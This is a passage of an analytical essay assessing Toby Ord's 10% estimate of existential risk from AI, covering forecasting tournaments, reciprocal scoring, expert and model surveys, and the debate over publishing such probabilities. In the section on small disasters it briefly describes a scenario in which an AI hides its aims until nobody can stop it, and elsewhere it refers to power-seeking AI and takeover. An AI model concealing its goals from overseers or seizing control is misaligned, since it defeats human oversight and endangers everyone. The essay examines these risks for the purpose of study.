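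Some of the debate was also poor. One participant recalled that only about a third of the team joined in, and that one member held that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another recalled people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Answers like these are not visible in the medians, but they are a reason not to put much weight on the second decimal place in 0.38%.

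### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute checked who had done best. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four results on AI. Three were scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

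| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The likelihood ratio in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress is closer to 2.5, the ratio between the two groups' averages, than to the figure of about 65 obtained by multiplying the ratios between the columns for all four results (own arithmetic). Multiplying them assumes that the results were independent, but they were far from it because all four depended on how fast language models improved.

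The specialists' greater accuracy on AI may not make them better judges of extinction risk. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, because experts did better on AI but worse on green technology. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, about twice the superforecasters' figure, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI they happened to be right.

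Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. They did not beat simple rules that predict no change or extend the present trend, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

The institute hoped to learn whose estimates of the long-range risks to trust, so it sorted participants by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate, so the result favours neither 0.38% nor 3%.

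This is weak evidence that skill does not matter over long ranges, because the test could easily have missed a real link. It used few questions about AI, and the participants were so similar in accuracy that luck could have decided much of the ranking. Forecasting Research Institute staff expect to learn more from the questions that settle in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%, so if he has, the result would favour the specialists by nine to one.

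Even a yes would be weak evidence about the risk once AGI exists. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving AGI an even chance by 2100, and now accepts that it is certain. The estimate doubles to 0.76% (own arithmetic). The sceptics in the 2023 study of disagreement mostly expected AI of roughly that kind by 2100 already, so their estimates would rise even less. People who misjudged the speed of AI might reasonably trust themselves less on its dangers, but they would then have reason to think their estimates could be too high as well as too low, and the tournament did not measure how much more doubt is warranted.

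### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to work hard on questions that nobody can settle. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends dividing skilled forecasters into two separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median. Closer predictions earn larger prizes, which the organisers can pay within days even if the question is about the year 2100.

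The method relies on everyone expecting everyone else to take the question seriously. If you expect the other group to research it carefully and come close to the truth, your best way to match them is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using the idea of a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to match one another without talking. If people expect each other to aim for accuracy, that answer should be the most accurate one available.

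Rewarding forecasters for agreeing does not necessarily produce careful forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. Agreement after serious work becomes the only stable outcome if the others know that at least one of the three always does the work, and if they all expect serious work to lead to the same answer.

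That last assumption is the one that fails for AI. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π. Setting the slope of the forecaster's total payoff to zero gives the best report:

report = (α × own best estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

If each person has one unbiased piece of information and no reason to think that others lean one way, the two estimates on the right are the same, and the best report is the honest one. But if a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, knows that the other group will say about 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, their best report is 1.9% (own arithmetic). They would report the lower number to match the other group, without having learned of any evidence that the risk is lower.

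If Ord had entered such a contest, his best answer would have been 3% when scored against the tournament's AI specialists and 0.38% when scored against its superforecasters. He could have won in either case while still believing 10%, so his score would have measured how well he knew the two groups.

Karger and colleagues recognise several of these dangers. Someone who expects the others to be biased will copy the bias, and someone with private information has a reason to ignore that information. They propose large teams to deal with private information. If each of 50 people on the other side has an independent 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or 0.5%. Large teams should help with facts, which people can look up and pass on, but they don't resolve differences in judgement. The tournament's participants had spent four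 months sharing facts and still disagreed.

Their remedy for bias is to recruit forecasters with excellent records, since nobody should expect such people to be systematically wrong. But those records cover short-range questions, and the 2025 check found no connection between forecasters' records and their views on AI in 2100.

The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. In June 2021, 1,284 people answered ten questions about the end of that month, including questions on Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. Some could win a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. They did as well on the main measure as people who could win a prize for matching what happened, and both groups did better than people whose prizes were drawn at random. On a second measure, which took in each person's whole range of possible outcomes, reciprocal scoring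 did slightly worse. However, the 17 superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so they had a reason to be accurate. In a contest about AI in 2100, no one, including the panel, would be competing for a prize based on the real outcome.

A second study was closer to the intended use. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of how 13 government policies would change American deaths from Covid. The teams' forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues think their ranking of the policies held up in hindsight. But the teams could draw on past epidemics and months of data about Covid.

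### Accuracy over decades

All of this matters more because there is almost no record of people forecasting well several decades ahead. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for one in 2019 and found that old long-range forecasts were usually too vague to score and rarely came with probabilities.

The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and three colleagues revisited forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for the forecasts about borders.

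So expertise can still improve forecasts made 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects. This is mildly encouraging for people who consult AI specialists, but Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, and AI changes quickly. He could also score the experts on many countries, some of which built a bomb and most of which didn't, whereas Ord's forecast has only one outcome and runs four times as long.

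In their paper on judging existential risk, Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, allow that the gains from better methods may be small and may not extend beyond one to five years. They think even that could save a great many lives. Such gains would not improve forecasts for most of the period to 2120.

### Recent numbers for different events

The newest forecasts come from leading language models. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of these forecasts. At launch it showed the median forecast of four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The median chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The dashboard updates often, and Harford later gave its figure for 2050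 as less than 5%.

The institute argues for listening to them because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting skill. This evidence has the same weakness as the superforecasters' records. A forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known, so the test cannot yet measure how well a model forecasts the year 2100.

AIRO also forecasts smaller disasters, involving a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, and Harford sees more promise in these. They are common enough to count, and people might learn something about larger disasters from them. Insurers think about floods this way, and the approach could work for accidents in which AI mishandles a power grid. It would work badly for the scenario Ord has most in mind, in which an AI hides its aims until nobody can stop it, because such an AI would cause few small disasters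 before the large one.

Human forecasters have answered similar questions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about disasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event will happen by 2035 if it happens at all, so this forecast will be easy to check fairly soon.

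One of the panel's questions was also close to Ord's 20%, his figure for the risk if AGI is built. When experts had to assume that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, their median probability of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 10%. It was 2% when they assumed slow progress, with AI remaining a capable assistant. The 10% is half of Ord's figure, but it leaves out takeovers with few deaths and includes disasters from which humanity would recover.

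AI researchers in general have been less consistent. In 2023, Katja Grace's team questioned 2,778 of them in the largest survey with full results. The 1,321 who answered one version of the question gave a median chance of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Ord's 10% falls between the two, and the mean is the better comparison because his figure is an average over a wide range. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the survey framed its questions.

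Grace ran the survey again in 2024. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a website of statistics about AI, reports that the median doubled to 10%. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey still described the 2024 results as coming soon, and researchers were still using the 2023 figures for comparison in November 2026. The 10% figure may be right, but its sourcing is too weak to rely on.

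Put side by side, the recent estimates look as though they disagree wildly, and part of the reason is that they are about different things:

| Source | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | About 5%, then over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI, with no end date |
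| Summit survey, February 2026 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | Median 5% | AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 |
| AIRO, September 2026 | Median 12.3% | AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 |
| Irving, 2026 | About 50% | AI more intelligent than people kills everyone |

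Carlsmith's event is the closest to Ord's, and his later estimate is about the same number but covers a period that ends 50 years earlier. At a constant hazard rate, 10% between 2022 and 2070 would become about 19% by 2120 (own arithmetic), so he was probably more worried than Ord had been. Geoffrey Irving's 50% covers only outcomes in which everyone dies. He would presumably give a higher figure if it included takeovers that leave people alive, which would put him even further from Ord.

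The summit's 25% is closer to Ord's estimate than it looks. The question did not mention AI, so the 25% should be compared with his one in six for existential catastrophe from all causes. Going from one in six to 25% takes a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 (own arithmetic). Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Under Ord's definition, a good future without human control might not count as an existential catastrophe.

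### Selection and copying

People who are more worried about existential risk may be more likely to attend a summit on it. Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 100 put the risk at 50% and the other 900 put it at 2%, for an average of 6.8%. If half of the worried group and one in 50 of the rest attend, the average in the room is 37% (own arithmetic, with invented numbers). Selection alone could therefore produce a figure close to the summit's 34%, without anyone learning anything new about the risk.

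A public event at Harvard shows the same effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey question. Before anyone on stage spoke, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. Most of the gap probably came from who chose to attend, though AI had also improved a great deal in the more than two years between the survey and the event.

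The summit's organisers acknowledged the selection effect. A critic thought the bias went further, because attendees had received memos by prominent people in the field and then answered questions on the same subjects. An organiser replied that many had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos. The dispute was mainly about priorities, but estimates of risk spread in the same way. Most people at such a meeting, and many of the researchers and forecasters in the table, have probably read Ord's book or at least know its estimate. When they give a figure near 10%, they may be repeating his estimate rather than confirming it.

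The loss of information from copying can be surprisingly large. If *n* people's errors all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 59 people and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is just under two. Adding more people hardly helps, because at that correlation the answer can never exceed two (own arithmetic). Nobody has measured the correlation for estimates of the risk from AI. It may be much lower than 0.5, but it can hardly be zero among people who read the same books and go to the same meetings.

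The language models may be the most extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The models learn from much the same mass of human writing, which includes a great deal about Ord's book and about people who agree with it, so their answers should not be counted as 241 independent estimates. Harford notes that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, in a recent interview, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. A model trained on thousands of remarks like this could answer 10% without weighing any evidence about AI.

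Carlsmith's estimate is less exposed to this problem, because he gave a probability for each of six steps, and a reader can dispute any of them without knowing what Ord thinks. But someone who already had a total in mind could still choose six probabilities that multiply to it.

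## Whether a number should have been given

Most of Ord's critics dispute the size of his number. A few think that nobody should put a number on this risk, or at least that no government should act on one.

### What a usable probability needs

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the most careful case against such numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton, and their argument runs roughly like this:

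1. A probability has no authority of its own. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.
2. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, so a forecaster who wants to influence it must be able to convince a sceptic.
3. There are only three ways to do that: a reference class (a set of similar past cases), a theory that yields the probability, or a record of good forecasts.
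4. Extinction by AI has no reference class, no theory and no forecaster with a relevant record.
5. Estimates of it are therefore guesses, and governments should not base policy on them.

The fourth claim needs the most support. An insurer can predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

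Their example of a theory is from a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, having worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. Astronomers have something nearly as good for asteroids, since thousands of small impacts let them calculate how often large ones should happen. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computation a human brain does and assume that AGI needs as much, but this doesn't help estimate whether people could control it.

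A single outcome isn't enough to judge a forecaster's track record, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing the accurate forecaster score higher. A habit of inflating tiny risks is therefore impossible to detect in practice. By the same formula, a judge could detect a forecaster who never went below 10% after roughly ten thousand forecasts (own arithmetic). The problem is therefore worse for disputes over 1% versus one in a million than for disputes over a figure like Ord's.

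Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no event has a single correct reference class, so AI differs from car accidents only in degree in this respect. They also don't mind academics forecasting extinction or companies using the results. Their complaint applies to a minister who quotes Ord's table, but by their standards Ord himself did little wrong, because he wrote for general readers, gave his reasons and labelled the table as his own judgement.

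Their case is weakest on what the minister should do instead. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, asks how much restrictions would increase it. Molly Hickman worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, so she had a stake in the answer, but a reader of the original essay raised the same difficulty. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. This seems right, because "negligible" is also a probability, though a vague one, and no reference class, theory or record supports it either.

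Hickman's main example is less convincing. In December 2021 Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasts were clearly more useful than the headlines, but that question was settled within three months, and Russia had invaded Ukraine before.

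### False precision

Michael Aird objected more mildly. He was surprised that Ord thought himself right to within a factor of three. When a reader suggested that Ord meant only that new information was unlikely to move him further than that, Aird replied that this was what surprised him. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* he also worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears, and admitted that learning Ord's estimates had moved his own views quite a lot towards them. He still thought the table was worth publishing, because it lets readers see where they disagree with Ord and gives them at least a rough idea of the odds.

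Officials may learn little from a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. In their view, policymakers turn experts' numbers back into the vague fears the experts started with, so both groups might as well use words.

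Words have the same problem, and it is harder to notice. Hickman cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned widely different probabilities to the same common phrases. If Khan had said she saw "a small risk", nobody would have discovered how far her idea of small was from everyone else's.

A single number can also hide how little its author knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those sides, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. It could be as low as 1/6, if the unseen sides are all blank, or as high as 4/6, if they all have stars. Lohn calls the lower figure the Belief and the upper one the Plausibility, and the gap between them comes from not knowing what is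 on the unseen sides.

In his scheme an expert divides 100% between certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. The probability is then:

P = C / (C + N)

Someone who assigns 10% to catastrophe, 90% to no catastrophe and 0% to ignorance has a probability of 10%. So does someone who assigns 0.1% to catastrophe, 0.9% to no catastrophe and 99% to ignorance (own arithmetic). The first person thinks nearly all the evidence is in, while the second thinks there is hardly any. Ord averaged over a broad range, so he is presumably much closer to the second, but both would give the same estimate of "one in ten".

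Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. This would take very little extra effort. Lohn accepts that the extra answers would also be guesses. His rules for combining several experts' answers can give odd results, and someone who has to weigh a risk against a cost will still need a single number.

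### Beard, Baum and better methods

If the problem is that Ord's number came from one person's judgement, a better method might help. Beard and colleagues graded the available methods on a scale from very low to high. Individual judgement got low to medium for rigour, very low for handling uncertainty, low for usefulness, and high only for ease. They also noticed that people seem to accept one well-known individual's judgement more readily than a group's, which may help explain why so many people quote Ord. They would like more use of structured methods such as Delphi, in which a panel of experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

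But a model doesn't guarantee a good number. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza will start a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, yet they differ by a factor of more than ten million, a gap rarely seen between guesses about AI.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, agreed that this trade-off exists but thought researchers could easily do better on both counts, since so many of them use even the easy methods badly.

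Beard and colleagues argued that society needs numbers because it must divide its efforts among many dangers and sometimes accept more of one to get less of another. Baum thought that decision-makers need the probability only some of the time, but that many decisions could depend on it. In their answer, Beard and colleagues added that the context affects which claims about probability are appropriate. A figure can be good enough to tell readers of a popular book which danger its author fears most but far too rough for a safety regulation.

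### The dispute over Hubinger's figure

The argument became much more public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic then posted his estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

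Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, called it "wildly irresponsible" to publish such a number in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He thinks most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment research assume it is an expert estimate, like an epidemiologist's forecast during Covid. Epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks to study and well-tested biology to rely on, whereas nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold also points out that Hubinger only left college in 2019. He doesn't object to warnings without numbers.

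Gold is probably right about how people hear the number. His point about Hubinger's age is weaker, because Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, also finds 10% reasonable, and because by Gold's own account the young researchers have no experts to defer to.

Ord, whose view is nearly the opposite of Gold's, thought it "almost irresponsible" to write his book without numbers. He gave Wiblin and colleagues the example of wearing a seat belt against perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of dying on the way to the shops. Both that risk and AI are worth taking seriously, but Ord thinks disaster from AI is 100,000 times as likely (own arithmetic).

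Without the figure in his post, Hubinger would have told readers only that he earnestly believes AI could kill everyone, and Ord could have written much the same in 2020. The figure lets readers see that the two men disagree. Spread evenly over a century, Ord's 10% comes to about 1% per decade, so Hubinger's figure is about ten times as high, even though he counts only extinction (own arithmetic). Joe Carlsmith defends giving numbers because they make disagreements easier to pursue.

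Harford worries instead that people give forecasts for many reasons besides helping someone decide, such as making small talk, attracting attention or building a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not help. He describes planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to the form it would take. Their total could have been exactly right without helping them foresee laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a reader can't learn from a probability of doom what would go wrong or who could prevent it, and Harford asks whether the "ritual exchange" of such estimates is a good way to begin a conversation about policy.

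This is hard to dispute as a description of social media. It is less fair to Ord, who put his number after a chapter on how people might lose control, although many more people see the number than read the chapter.

### Decisions that cannot wait

A policymaker who rejects every available estimate still has to decide something. Price (2023) makes this point in *Big Bang, Low Bar* with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned that rubber seals called O-rings might fail in the cold, though they had no large trials to prove it. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven.

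Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who used to direct research on existential risk there, argues that probabilities in risk management are often rough and disputed, but that people have to get them from experts' judgement when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude standard for AI.

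The cases differ in obvious ways, some of which Price mentions. The engineers had designed the part that failed, and the launch was the next morning, whereas AGI had no launch date. The case also gives only mixed support for using numbers. The engineers gave their good warning in words. NASA's managers gave false comfort when they said they aimed for a catastrophic failure in only one launch in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, showed how false that comfort was by comparing the managers' figure with the risk estimated by NASA's engineers, about one in 100.

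Narayanan and Kapoor put more of the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom, while Price puts more of it on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it could kill billions of people. These are views about which mistake is worse, not evidence about how likely the catastrophe is.

Price also considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost everything, since someone can always claim a tiny chance of a huge disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That is true, but it won't satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the claimed probabilities are worthless.

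### Ord's own test of risk estimates

Twelve years before his book, Ord had written about how far anyone should trust a risk estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

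Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Such flaws do happen, as when a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the argument for its safety.

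Ord and colleagues say the correction hardly matters for larger risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. But they had in mind scientific arguments that fail perhaps one time in a thousand, and the argument about AI is much more likely to fail. If it has a 50% chance of being sound, and the risk would still be 1% if it isn't, the estimate falls from 10% to 5.5% (my arithmetic, with invented probabilities).

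Applying this correction to Ord's figure would be wrong if he had already made it. He says that his 10% is an average over everything he thinks possible, which should include the possibility that his argument fails. In that case 10% is the total risk, and with the same invented probabilities, the risk if his argument is sound would have to be 19%. Nobody can tell from the book how much he allowed for his argument failing. Aird was more surprised that Ord sounded so sure of the order of magnitude because he knew of Ord's earlier work on this problem.

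To lower the estimate from 10% to 1% under the formula, a critic who thinks the risk would be 0.1% if Ord's argument failed has to be about 91% sure that it fails. The correction has the largest proportional effect on very low estimates. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind James Fodor's estimate of one in 2,000 is flawed, and the risk would then be 5%, the total is about 0.55%, eleven times his figure (own arithmetic).

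Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Ord's calculation in 2020 was a single multiplication, so it is safe, but his theory or model could be wrong. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They understood the physics far better than anyone understands AGI. A similar gap in the argument about AI could mean the true risk is higher or lower than Ord thinks.

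They advise catching such mistakes by testing the estimate against smaller disasters, having other people reproduce it independently, and having a hostile team attack it. Only the last is easy to do for an estimate of AI risk. There may be no smaller disasters to count because, as one of Aird's readers pointed out, an AI with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone.

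### When 2% and 10% lead to the same decision

Ord says that a 2% risk and a 10% risk warrant much the same action. Whether he is right depends on the decision, but where he is, much of the argument about precision is irrelevant.

A precaution is worth its cost if:

risk × share of the risk it removes × loss > cost

Dividing the cost by the other two terms gives the lowest risk at which the precaution is worthwhile. The choice between 2% and 10% matters only if this threshold lies between them. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that each life is worth $1 million, and that a programme would remove a hundredth of the risk (own arithmetic, with invented numbers):

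| Cost of the programme | Lowest risk at which it is worthwhile | Worthwhile at 2%? | Worthwhile at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.125% | Yes | Yes |
| $5 trillion | 6.25% | No | Yes |
| $10 trillion | 12.5% | No | No |

Ord's claim therefore holds for cheap precautions, such as alignment research and safety testing. It also holds for anyone who applies Price's aviation standard, since by that standard a 2% risk is 200,000 times too high and a 10% risk is a million times too high. But it doesn't hold for the lowest estimates, because at a risk of 0.01% even the $100 billion programme would not be worth its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the numbers for this reason. They think a government that believed in a 1% risk to billions of lives would have to consider stopping AI development altogether, and would be doing so on the basis of a guess.

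Ord would also count the loss of all future generations, which makes the loss far greater and lowers every threshold. If the loss were a thousand times as large, even the $10 trillion programme would be worthwhile at a risk of about 0.01%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about God's existence. Ord told his interviewers that nobody needs to argue by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of lives. He thought it was enough to point out that people could lose everything they value.

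The exact number matters much more when people have to choose which danger to work on. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, or about 3%. A 10% risk from AI would be three times as large, but a 2% risk would be smaller. A donor who thought money would cut either risk by the same proportion should give to AI work in the first case and to pandemic work in the second.

The size of the estimate also matters when a precaution creates a danger of its own. Ord thinks that wars between great powers add more than a percentage point of existential risk this century. Suppose that enforcing a worldwide ban on AGI would halve the risk from AI but add two percentage points of risk from war. If the risk from AI is 10%, the ban lowers total risk by three points and is worth having. If it is 2%, the ban raises total risk by one point (own arithmetic, with invented numbers). Giving more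 weight to future generations does not settle whether to impose the ban, because both risks threaten them.
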